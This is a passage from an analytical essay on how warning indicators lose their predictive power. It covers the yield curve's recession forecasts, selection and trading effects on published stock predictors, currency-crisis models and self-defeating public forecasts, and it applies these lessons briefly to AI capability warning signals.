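Rudebusch and Williams had more data because they studied forecasts for every quarter, not just the inversions. They compared the yield curve with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have estimated every quarter since late 1968 how likely output is to fall in the current quarter and each of the next four. The survey typically has about 34 respondents. Because the survey question is about falling output, Rudebusch and Williams counted any quarter in which output fell as a recession quarter. This rule captures 14 of NBER's 21 recession quarters and adds five that NBER doesn't count.

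Their rival forecaster was a formula with a single input:

probability of recession = N(α + β × spread)

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. β is negative, so a lower spread means a higher probability. The New York Fed publishes in *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) a similar formula for a recession twelve months ahead, with α at −0.5333 and β at −0.6330. The spread in July 2026 was 0.78 percentage points, which gives a 15% chance of recession. A spread of zero gives 30%, and a spread of minus one gives 54%.

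To avoid giving the formula the benefit of hindsight, Rudebusch and Williams re-estimated α and β for each quarter from 1968 to early 2007, using only the data available at the time. They also used the previous quarter's spread, which the survey's respondents would already have known. The table shows the typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error), where 0 is perfect. The last row, calculated from their list of recession quarters, shows the error for someone who always gave the true base rate as the probability (12% over the full period and 5% from 1988).

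| Forecast for | Professionals, 1968–2007 | Yield curve, 1968–2007 | Professionals, 1988–2007 | Yield curve, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.261 | 0.313 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| One quarter ahead | 0.291 | 0.296 | 0.196 | 0.238 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.214 | 0.222 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.244 | 0.218 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.259 | 0.220 |
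| Base rate every time | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The professionals were better at judging the current quarter, when they could see production and employment figures that the formula didn't use, but the formula was better at forecasting three and four quarters ahead. That advantage was statistically significant in five of six tests over the full period, and in half of them over the period from 1988, when economists should have known about the yield curve.

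The later result is less impressive when compared with the base rate. Four quarters ahead, the formula's error after 1987 was almost the same as that of a constant 5% forecast, though nobody could have known in advance that 5% was the right figure. Output fell in only four of those 77 quarters, so the period offered few chances to show that the formula could spot a recession. The professionals did worse than the formula largely because they kept putting the chance of a recession at around 20% through two long expansions. Rudebusch and Williams agree that this explains much of the gap, but add that the formula also did better in the quarters when output fell.

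Their better evidence that publicity didn't weaken the signal is that the estimates of α and β barely changed after the mid-1980s. A forecaster who calculated them in 1988 and never updated them would have been nearly as accurate as one who updated them every quarter.

Later researchers reached similar results. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the 2007–09 recession, varied the start and end dates, and tried other measures of output. The findings held up every time. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the evaluation to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at forecasting further ahead. FORRT's *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in a database of replications, records both as successes. But Coe and Vahey's study barely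 tests the latest inversion. With Rudebusch and Williams's timing, a four-quarter-ahead forecast for the end of 2023 uses the spread from the third quarter of 2022, before ten-year yields fell below three-month ones.

The professionals did badly even though the formula was public and took minutes to use. According to Rudebusch and Williams, forecasters often acknowledged the curve's record but argued that it didn't apply this time, because the economy had changed or something unusual was affecting interest rates. Evidently, a signal can be public for two decades and the experts who should be using it can still give it too little weight. The record from 1988 to 2007 is therefore good evidence that publication alone did little to reduce the curve's predictive power, but it doesn't show much about what happens once people act on a signal. The survey covers only professional forecasters, though,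 and investors, company managers or the Federal Reserve may have paid more attention to the curve.

### The recession that didn't come

By 2022 the yield curve was getting much more attention. The ten-year yield fell below the two-year yield on 5 July, according to Fortune (2023). The ten-year/three-month spread, which Harvey uses, fell from 2.34 percentage points in May to almost minus one in December, and had been negative since mid-November. Bloomberg reported that many Wall Street firms expected a recession in 2023 or early 2024. This time, many professionals' forecasts matched the curve's signal, although the fastest rise in interest rates in decades gave them another reason to expect a recession.

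The economy instead grew by 2.5% in 2023. Woods and Ma (2024) reported in *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?* that the wait for a recession passed the 23-month record in October 2024. By then some analysts had turned to watching for the end of the inversion, because in past cycles the curve had returned to normal shortly before the recession began. BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024) examined both signals and concluded that the inversion looked like a false positive. An inversion can be judged a false positive only if the predicted recession has a deadline, since there will always be another recession eventually.

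As of August 2026, the NBER had dated no business-cycle peak after February 2020. It dates recessions in retrospect, so it could still add one, but recent figures make that unlikely. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but that unemployment was 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025.

#### Distorted long-term rates

One explanation is that an unusually low term premium was holding down long-term rates, which can invert the curve even when investors expect steady growth. Removing an estimate of the premium from the spread should then make the signal more accurate, but it doesn't. *Unpredictable Recessions* (2021), a Federal Reserve note, scores versions of the spread on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best version scored 0.90 before adjustment for the term premium and 0.82 after. In Econbrowser's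 *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn summarises tests he ran with Laurent Ferrara, in which adding the term premium hardly changed the results.

A related explanation has more support. Investors may have expected short-term rates to fall because inflation was falling, without expecting a recession. Harvey pointed out in January 2023 that traders expected inflation to slow, and that his original model used yields adjusted for inflation. When Chinn and Ferrara added the expected change in unemployment to their model, the probability of a recession in 2024 fell below their 40% alarm level. But the revised model missed the 2008–09 recession.

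#### Savings, jobs and debt

The economy was also unusual in ways that made a recession less likely, according to a list by Harvey that Research Affiliates published in February 2024. Consumers had built up $2.1 trillion of extra savings during the pandemic and were still spending them. Job openings exceeded job seekers by 6 million in March 2022 and still by about 2.5 million in early 2024, so people who lost their jobs could find new ones quickly. Homeowners had far more equity than before the 2008 crisis.

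Such a list is easy to compile after the fact, and every expansion is unusual in some way. Researchers have tested the debt explanation most directly. A rise in interest rates hurts less if debts are small or borrowers have fixed their rates. The debt service ratio measures the share of income that households and firms spend on interest and repayments. In Chinn and Ferrara's model, the spread alone explained about 33% of the variation in American recessions before 2020, and 26% with later years included (on a standard approximate measure for such models). Adding the debt service ratio raised the figure to 57% and removed the false alarm for 2024. The false alarm disappeared even when they estimated the model only on data from before 2020, so it is less likely that they had simply fitted the model to the missing recession. An earlier Econbrowser post had also proposed the ratio while a recession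 still seemed possible.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* (2026), Mufan Chen of the University of Wisconsin tested the yield curve in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chen estimated models for each country on monthly data from 1995 to 2021, then used them to forecast recessions twelve months ahead, from 2022 to early 2026. One model used only the spread, another added the short-term interest rate, and a third added the debt service ratio. The yield curve inverted in every country except Japan in 2022, but recessions did not consistently follow. For the United States, both models without the debt ratio gave a high probability of a recession in 2024.

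Adding the ratio improved the forecasts for five countries and worsened them for France, Germany and Japan. The German result conflicts with Chinn and Ferrara's finding that the ratio explained the missing recession there too. Chen warns that some countries had weak industrial output that nobody classified as a recession, so a few of the false alarms may have been partly right.

Chen concludes that the curve still contains useful information, but the test is only weak evidence for this. Chen measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. The best models generally scored well below 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every month. That is easy to beat when recessions are rare. In a country with no recession during the test, forecasting 10% every month would score 0.01. The United States had no recession during the test, so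 anything that lowered the model's probabilities would have improved its score, whether or not debt had anything to do with it.

#### Firms and the central bank acting on the signal

Harvey gave a different explanation in January 2023, when he told Bloomberg that the curve was probably giving a false signal, partly because it had become so well known. He argued that companies and consumers who saw the inversion would save more and avoid big investments, which would leave them in better shape and make a serious recession less likely. The Capital Spectator's *Is The Yield Curve A Reliable Predictor Of Recession?* contrasts his later doubts, when he cited the adage that "once a signal for forecasting becomes popular it stops working", with his statement in a 2019 interview that the yield curve "doesn't give a false signal".

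A year later, Harvey expected much slower growth, because his earlier optimism had depended on the Federal Reserve ending its rate rises, Rosen (2024) reports in *The inventor of the market's most famous recession indicator*. Harvey also said the curve had become "causal", because firms that saw it cut their spending, which slowed the economy. He thought the curve might eventually lose its ability to forecast, but that it had not done so yet. Ma reports that in August 2024 he told CNBC that firms' caution could produce a downturn "without a hard landing".

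In Harvey's account, attention to the yield curve both slows growth and protects against a deep recession. These effects can coexist, but the first makes the indicator's recession forecasts more likely to come true and the second makes them less likely to. Without an estimate of the size of each effect, his theory fits almost any outcome. For example, it implies that the signal would have helped to cause a recession if one had come in 2024, and that it may have helped to prevent one, since none came.

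Harvey's evidence is that firms invested less in 2023 and that many cut their workforce by 5–10%. But the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate from near zero to over 5%, which would reduce investment whether or not managers watched the yield curve. Testing the theory would require comparing firms that paid attention to the inversion with similar firms that didn't, and Harvey doesn't make that comparison. His claim about consumers is harder to defend. In 2023 he expected them to respond to the signal by saving more, yet in Research Affiliates he attributed that year's growth mainly to consumers spending their savings.

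Rate cuts in response to the yield curve's warning can't explain why the economy kept growing through the 20 months or so to August 2024. The central bank raised rates by another full percentage point in 2023, after the curve had inverted, and in August 2024 Harvey was still urging it to start cutting.

#### Chance

The last explanation is that the signal was as reliable as ever and happened to miss this time. The New York Fed's formula, which uses only data up to 2009, makes this easy to believe. With the spread near minus one percentage point, as in December 2022, the formula gives a 46% chance of no recession a year later. Even at minus 1.5 points, that chance would be 34%. Anyone who thought the inversion made a recession nearly certain was relying on the signal's run of eight successes rather than the formula.

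That run would not have been very surprising even for a weaker signal. If each inversion had a one-in-five chance of being a false alarm, the chance of eight correct signals in a row would be 17%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in nine would be 87%. Harvey told Woods and Ma that false signals were "inevitable" from such a simple model.

Chance and low debt burdens can both be part of the explanation, and they have more evidence behind them than the idea that attention weakened the signal. The curve also seems to have weakened well before 2022. Chinn and Kucko (2014), in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve across Countries and Time*, found that its predictive power across several advanced economies had declined in the later half of their data, with some recovery before the 2007–09 recession. They measured how well it predicted economic activity in general. That relationship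 may be less stable than the curve's link to recessions, a difference Rudebusch and Williams also note.

People still watch the yield curve despite the false alarm. In September 2026, when the ten-year/two-year spread fell to about 0.2 percentage points, the bank UBS said the curve could soon invert, as it had before past recessions. Phillips pointed out that the ten-year/three-month spread, which has the better record, was then about one percentage point and rising. In October the Cleveland Fed used its model to estimate a 10.6% chance of a recession within a year.

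### The Sahm rule and the leading index

Two other well-known American signals also pointed to a recession in those years. The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. It is meant to detect a recession soon after it starts, so it has little or no lead time but should give fewer false alarms than a forecast. U.S. Bank describes it as normally reliable and notes that it signalled a recession in 2024. The indicator later returned to normal, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) gives a reading of zero.

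The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes a Leading Economic Index that combines measures such as building permits, working hours and new orders. Fortune reported that by May 2023 it had fallen for 14 months in a row. A long decline is not always followed by a recession, so the group's recession signal requires the index to be falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months, with weakness widespread among its components (Conference Board, 2026). Rudebusch and Williams cite studies from 1989 and 1991 that had already found the index gave poor warnings of recessions.

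These three failures are not independent evidence. As Econbrowser points out, the leading index includes a version of the yield spread, so an inversion automatically lowers it. The Sahm rule uses separate data, but it had been public for only about five years when it failed, so decades of attention can't explain its failure. An unusual economy after the pandemic could explain all three failures.

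## Decline through selection and trading

The yield curve kept most of its predictive power for decades after economists publicised it, but many other published signals have done worse than their early records suggested. Two common causes are selection, which weakens an indicator even if nobody watches it, and trading, which weakens it only once investors act on it. They are easy to confuse because both make a signal look good in the study that introduced it and worse afterwards.

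### How selection flatters an indicator

If a researcher tests 55 indicators that have no predictive power, using a test that a useless indicator passes one time in twenty, almost three will pass on average. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The researcher can then publish an indicator that has a convincing record but no predictive power.

Most candidates in economics have some connection with the event, so selection usually exaggerates a real effect. Suppose an indicator's measured performance is its true performance plus luck, both follow bell curves across the candidates, and the average candidate has no predictive power. The indicator's expected performance in new data is then

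measured performance × V / (V + L),

where V is the variance of true performance across the candidates and L is the variance of luck. If V and L are equal, an indicator will on average lose half of its apparent performance as soon as the original data end. A longer record reduces L, and so reduces the loss. Keeping the indicator secret makes no difference.

### Three periods in the life of a stock-market signal

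In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff separated the effects of selection and trading by using the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication in a journal. During that gap, the signal's performance should no longer be inflated by the luck that helped researchers find it, but few investors know about the signal yet.

They collected 97 predictors from 80 studies, each meant to show which shares will do better than others. Momentum, for example, is the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep outperforming. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the best prospects and short selling the fifth with the worst. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares, and profit if the price falls.)

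| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 0.150 points (26%) |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 0.337 points (58%) |

The estimated falls come from a regression:

return of predictor i in month t = αᵢ + β₁ × gap + β₂ × published + error

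Here αᵢ is the predictor's average return in the original sample. "Gap" equals 1 in months between the end of the sample and publication, and "published" equals 1 in months after publication; both are 0 otherwise. The plain averages imply slightly different falls, of 31% and 55%, largely because they weight every predictor equally, regardless of how many months of data it has.

If luck explained everything, returns would drop to zero as soon as the original sample ended. If the predictors reflected pricing mistakes that investors corrected after reading about them, returns would persist during the gap before publication and disappear afterward. If the extra returns were payment for taking risk, publication wouldn't matter, because investors would still want that payment. None of these explanations fits the results on its own. Returns were 26% lower during the gap than in the original sample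 and 58% lower after publication, but they did not disappear. The difference between the two declines leaves about 32 percentage points to attribute to publication.

McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper bound on the effect of selection, because some investors trade on a study before a journal publishes it. Drafts typically appeared online about a year before publication, and trading in the relevant shares had already increased in that time. The timing also suggests that selection was not the only cause. Selection should reduce returns as soon as the sample ends, yet returns were about as high in the first 12 months afterwards as before. This is only weak evidence, because the estimate for a single year is noisy.

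There is better evidence that investors acted on the published studies. After publication, trading volume in the relevant shares was 18.7% higher than in the original sample, and the dollar value of trading was 9.7% higher. Short sellers also focused more on shares with poor prospects. In the original samples, the proportion of a company's shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for these shares than for shares with good prospects. After publication, the difference was about 0.46 points. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors based on shares that are cheap and easy to trade, as we would expect if traders were competing away the profit.

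A general fall in trading costs could have caused some of this decline, since most of these studies appeared as trading was getting cheaper. But when McLean and Pontiff removed the effects of anything that affected all predictors in the same month, returns were still 0.310 points lower after publication, a fall of 53%. In their main estimate, about 42% of the original return remained, even though people in this market have a strong incentive to use up a profitable signal.

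### Other countries and unpublished signals

*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) repeated the analysis with 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found that the United States was the only country where returns reliably declined after publication. Investors everywhere can read American finance journals, so publication alone is probably not enough to weaken a signal. Jacobs and Müller conclude that the predictors mostly reflect real pricing mistakes, and that barriers to trading may keep investors from correcting those mistakes in other countries.

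This supports the trading explanation but doesn't rule out selection. If researchers found most of the predictors in American data, luck would have inflated the American returns but not the foreign ones, so the American returns would have fallen further even if nobody had traded on the predictors. A moderate decline is also harder to detect in a small market with noisy returns.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) raise a more serious challenge in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They generated 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using theory. For each of 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that passed a standard statistical test over the years in which that predictor was originally tested. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns on average, and the selected ratios kept 51%. If publication removes a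 third of a predictor's returns, the unpublished ratios should have kept a larger share than the published predictors.

The two findings may be compatible. Luck may account for more of the decline in the mined ratios than in the published predictors, and trading may account for less, with the total declines similar by coincidence. Many of the mined ratios also captured ideas that researchers later published, such as the poor returns of companies that issue a lot of shares or debt. Investors who traded on the published versions would have weakened similar unpublished ratios too, and some investors may have mined the accounts themselves.

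Another test by Chen and colleagues supports trading as the explanation. They took the 20 kinds of accounting measure that predicted returns best between 1963 and 1980. The returns did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they fell to about 40% of their original level. Selection can't explain a decline that began 24 years after the selection period ended. Cheaper access to information over the internet could explain it, as could investors learning from academic research. However, these measures were less exposed to luck than most, because each was an average of up to 65 ratios.

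Both causes seem real, but the split between them, 26 points and 32, is much less certain than it looks, because under the three-period method any further decline after publication counts as an effect of publication, whatever caused it. Chen and colleagues also found that having a good explanation did little to protect a predictor from decline. Predictors that the original studies had explained as a reward for risk should have lasted best, but if anything they did worse than the mined ratios.

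### Forecasts that failed without any trading

Recessions and currency crises show the effect of selection more clearly, because investors can't eliminate a recession by trading on a forecast of it. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1993), Stock and Watson investigated the failure of their own index, which estimated the probability that the United States would be in recession six months later. They had chosen its seven indicators from a list of 55, using data from 1959 to September 1988, and published the index monthly from May 1989.

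The index peaked at 32% in March 1989, when no recession was close. In June 1990, a month before the economy peaked and a recession began, it stood at 5%. It reached 14% in November, when the recession was well under way.

The table compares this index with the best of the currency-crisis models described below. Each row counts monthly forecasts, so a single recession or crisis contributes many hits or misses.

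| Model | Data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession index, alarm level 50% | Used to build it (to September 1988) | 76% | 6% | 30% |
| Recession index, alarm level 50% | New (October 1988 to October 1991) | 0% | 0% | No alarms |
| Currency-crisis model, alarm level 25% | Used to build it (1970 to April 1995) | 41% | 15% | 63% |
| Currency-crisis model, alarm level 25% | New (May 1995 to December 1997) | 25% | 15% | 63% |

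Stock and Watson checked whether their formula was too elaborate, but much simpler formulas with the same seven indicators failed about as badly. The index had also done well at first, with errors in forecasting growth from October 1988 to April 1990 about half as large as in the data used to build it. That is hard to explain if its good record had been mostly luck.

The main problem was that selection had favoured indicators suited to one kind of recession, and the 1990 recession was different. Three of the seven indicators were interest rates or differences between them, which had worked well because high interest rates had accompanied the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s. The yield curve, measured here with ten-year and one-year bonds, was inverted just before the economy peaked in 1973, 1980 and 1981, but not in the summer of 1990. It gets credit for predicting the 1990 recession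 because of an earlier inversion, which had ended by then. Interest rates weighed less on the economy in 1990, and the downturn came with a collapse in confidence and fears of a war in the Persian Gulf.

Almost all of the 45 indicators Stock and Watson examined missed the 1990 downturn. The exceptions included building permits, consumer expectations and job advertisements. They then searched 16,383 combinations of 15 indicators. They left out interest rates and exchange rates, and included several indicators they already knew had done well. The best combination would have put the chance of a recession at 84% to 92% between July and October 1990, but it would have given little warning of the recessions that began in 1969 and 1973.

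The next recession, in 2001, showed the danger of choosing indicators to fit the last failure. Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?*, report that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was one of the few useful indicators. Forecasters who had dropped interest rates after 1990 would have missed that signal.

#### Currency crises

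Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how much warning three existing models would have given of the 1997 Asian crisis, when several countries' currencies collapsed. Two did no better than guesswork. The best, by the economists Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, estimates the probability of a crisis within 24 months from measures such as exports and foreign reserves. Even this model gave Thailand and Indonesia a probability below 17% throughout 1996, while Brazil and the Philippines, which it did not count as crisis countries, were above 30%.

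With an alarm level of 25%, the model's hit rate fell from 41% in the data used to build it to 25% in the new data. An alarm multiplied the odds of a crisis by 2.7 in the original data but by only about 1.7 in the new data, though the size of this decline is uncertain because the new data contain few separate crises. The false-alarm ratio stayed at 63% even though alarms had become less informative, because crises had become more common.

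Berg and Pattillo also showed that the original selection of indicators was fragile. Kaminsky and colleagues had found 12 informative indicators. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the analysis for the same 20 countries and years, only eight of them still looked informative, possibly because of small revisions to the data. In the original analysis, alarms from falling share prices were about half as common in quiet periods as before crises, but in the repeat they were almost twice as common in quiet periods as before crises.

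One of the two models that failed completely had seven coefficients estimated from only 20 countries. It explained 69% of the variation in how severely a crisis in 1994–95 hit those countries. With revised data and three more countries, this dropped to 44%. For 1997, the most successful version explained 5% of the variation in how countries ranked. One of the model's creators later modified it to fit both crises, but according to Berg and Pattillo, the new version performed poorly on the crises of 1998.

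Later results were less discouraging. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports on models that International Monetary Fund staff had tracked since 1999. One longer-range model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two short-range private-sector models generally did poorly. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) found that simple models, estimated on earlier data, would have predicted the 2007–08 banking crisis in many countries from credit growth, asset-price booms and imbalances with other countries. But this was an easier test than the one in 1997, because by 2018 researchers already knew which indicators had mattered. As Berg and Pattillo argue, a tough test requires events that happened after the model was designed.

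### Which of these problems applies to AI

Selection can affect AI warning signals too, if people choose them because they tracked past progress. There are many benchmarks to choose from and few capability jumps to check them against. Suppose 50 independent measures each speed up in 20% of quarters, for reasons unrelated to any jump. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them sped up just before both of two jumps. If someone picks that measure as a warning signal, it will probably fail to predict later jumps, and people may wrongly blame the attention it received.

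The same problem affects forecasters who become prominent because they predicted the last jump. The problem is less serious for direct tests of dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute built its Zero Energy range because the ability to break into a hardened network matters in itself. The test's value therefore doesn't depend on a pattern that someone found in past data.

Stock and Watson's experience suggests that trend measures could also fail because the next jump may have a different cause from earlier ones. A measure that tracked progress well while people did most AI research could mislead once AI does much of it. A longer record from the earlier period would not prevent this, just as 30 years of data did not keep their index from failing in 1990.

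Trading is a much smaller threat. Suppose high scores on a hacking test had regularly come before a rise in cybersecurity shares. Once investors noticed, they would buy as soon as a new score appeared, and the later rise would shrink or disappear. The test would then predict share returns poorly, but it would detect a model's ability to break into networks as well as before, because trading would not change that ability. The 32-point decline that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication is therefore weak evidence of how fast a capability signal will lose its predictive power. Share prices could still affect AI progress indirectly, because a company whose shares have risen can raise money for computing power more cheaply.

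## When acting on a warning changes the outcome

Investors who trade on a recession warning move share prices but have little effect on the recession. When a central bank, a hospital team or an AI company responds to a warning, it may prevent the event or help to cause it. Economists have worried about this since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast the economy. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning that people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and that their actions would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong.

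### When a public forecast can still be right

Two papers from 1954 showed that the last step doesn't follow. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public predictions, which people can act on, and asked whether a public prediction could come true even after people had reacted to it.

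Let f be the published probability of an event, such as a banking crisis, and let R(f) be the event's actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if f = R(f). Suppose the risk is 80% when nobody expects a crisis, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point:

R(f) = 0.8 − 0.5f

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a risk of f, people take precautions that reduce the actual risk to 0.8 − 0.5f. A forecast of 80% will be wrong, because precautions reduce the risk to 40%. A forecast of 40% will also be wrong, because people take fewer precautions and the risk is 60%. But if the forecaster publishes 0.8/1.5, or about 53%, people take just enough precautions to make the forecast correct.

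Correcting the forecast after each failure gives 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani note that this endless series of corrections had persuaded people that correct public prediction was impossible. Here the corrections approach 53%, but a correct forecast can exist even when the corrections don't approach it. If R(f) = 1 − f, a forecaster who starts at 80% will alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although 50% would be correct.

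Forecasts can also help to cause the event. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody expects it to, but worried depositors withdraw their money:

R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f

The correct public forecast is 40%. It will have an excellent record, because banks given this forecast will fail 40% of the time. But half of those failures would not have happened if depositors had heard nothing. A forecaster who always published 0% would be wrong by 20 percentage points but would do much less damage.

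Both examples have a correct forecast because R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes the risk jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the general result with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of a continuous R is an unbroken line inside the square from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch that diagonal somewhere.

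An accurate public forecast can be impossible if the authorities act only when the forecast passes a fixed level. Suppose they act only if the forecast is above 50%, and their action cuts the risk from 80% to 30%. If the forecast is 50% or less, nobody acts and the risk stays at 80%, so the forecast is too low. If the forecast is above 50%, the authorities act and the risk falls to 30%, so the forecast is too high. No public forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows. This problem arises with any fixed alarm level if the response is strong enough to bring the risk back below that level. AI companies' capability thresholds could therefore have the same effect on forecasts of harm.

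A forecast can be correct if the authorities respond gradually. Suppose the event has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 30% chance if the authorities do. If the chance that they act rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to 100% at a forecast of 55%, a forecast of about 51% is correct. The forecaster could also publish the 80% and 30% figures as two conditional forecasts. Both can be correct, although only one can be tested on any given occasion.

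#### How often the result applies

The 1954 result assumes that people's reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (Polakow, Gebbie and Flint, 2026) reports Henshel's objection that real social reactions rarely are, so the result rarely applies. How much this matters depends on the size of the jumps. An election result can change only by whole votes, but with millions of voters the error is too small to matter. A rule that triggers the full response at one alarm level creates a large jump, which a larger population won't shrink.

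Economists have also disagreed about how common the exceptions are. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

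Finding the correct forecast may be harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. Some people in it do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while others copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people do the opposite, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone copies others and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could be.

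### What prevention does to the record

Most of the indicators people watch give alarms rather than probabilities, and prevention can badly distort their records. In the original example, 120 events occurred in 1,000 months, and the indicator signalled 108 of them and gave 88 false alarms. The table shows what its record would be under different responses to the same 196 alarms.

| What people do after an alarm | Events | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms followed by an event |
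|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 108 | 88 | 90% | 10% | 55% |
| Prevent half of the 108 events | 66 | 54 | 142 | 82% | 15% | 28% |
| Prevent 105 of the 108 events | 15 | 3 | 193 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Cause an event after a quarter of the false alarms | 142 | 130 | 66 | 92% | 8% | 66% |

If people prevent half of the 108 events they are warned about, the share of alarms followed by an event drops from 55% to 28%. The indicator still detects danger as well as before, and its benefit is the 54 events prevented. If people prevent 105 of the 108, an event is no more likely after an alarm than at any other time, so anyone who looked only at the record would conclude that the indicator was worthless. The indicator's record improves only in the last row, where the alarms do harm.

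The rough test from the tornado example was that a falling hit rate and a rising false-alarm rate together mean lost predictive power. That test therefore fails when people can prevent the event. Alarms in the second row predict the observed events less well, but they predict what would have happened without a response as well as before.

Confusing the two can be expensive. Suppose each precaution costs a fifth of the loss from an event and halves the chance of that event. Taking precautions after all 196 alarms then costs as much as about 39 events and prevents 54, so it is worthwhile. Events now follow only 28% of alarms, and an analyst might mistake this for the rate without precautions. The analyst would then calculate that precautions prevent events after only 14% of alarms and are not worth a cost of 20%. If people stopped taking precautions as a result, 54 more events would occur.

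### Central banks and bank regulators

Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, applied this argument to economists who judged indicators by how well they had forecast inflation. In his simplest model, inflation is

π = s + u + ε,

where s is the indicator's reading, u is the effect of the central bank's policy, and ε is unpredictable. The bank keeps inflation steadiest by setting u = −s, which cancels the pressure that the indicator detects. Inflation is then equal to ε, and a statistical test will find that s has no power to forecast it. An economist who told the bank to ignore s on this evidence would be giving bad advice, because the indicator looks useless only while the bank uses it perfectly.

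This could also affect how we interpret the yield curve's record. Woodford cites Goodfriend's argument that movements in an interest-rate spread had largely guided the Federal Reserve for at least a decade. A weaker link between interest-rate spreads and later economic activity could partly reflect successful policy, but it could equally reflect a change in the economy. The forecasting record alone can't distinguish the two.

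Woodford then supposes that the central bank can't observe s and must rely on a private forecaster who can. If the bank responds to a forecast f with u = −λf, the correct forecast is s/(1 + λ). Cancelling the inflationary pressure completely would require λ = 1 + λ, which is impossible. If the bank removed all predictable inflation, the forecaster would correctly forecast no change every time, and the bank would learn nothing from the forecasts.

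The bank can get close by responding very strongly. With λ at 9, only a tenth of the pressure reaches inflation. But the forecast also shows only a tenth of it, so a forecasting error of one percentage point would produce a policy error of nine points. Using a fuller model, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) similarly found in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* that strictly targeting private inflation forecasts is usually inconsistent with everyone having correct expectations, and that policies close to it tend to work badly. They concluded that central banks need their own model of the economy.

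#### Prices that anticipate a rescue

Regulators who watch share or bond prices have a similar problem. Suppose a weak bank would be worth 40 without help and 70 after a rescue, while a sound bank is worth 70. If investors expect the regulator to rescue the weak bank, both banks will trade at 70, and the price won't reveal which one needs rescuing. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) gives the example of a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or is bad and investors expect the board to act.

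In their model, prices remain useful only to a regulator who already has fairly good information from elsewhere. A regulator with precise information can combine it with the price and act correctly. With moderately precise information, the regulator may misread the market and intervene too much or too little. With poor information, the regulator can't learn enough from the price to act as intended, even though investors in the model know the firm's true condition.

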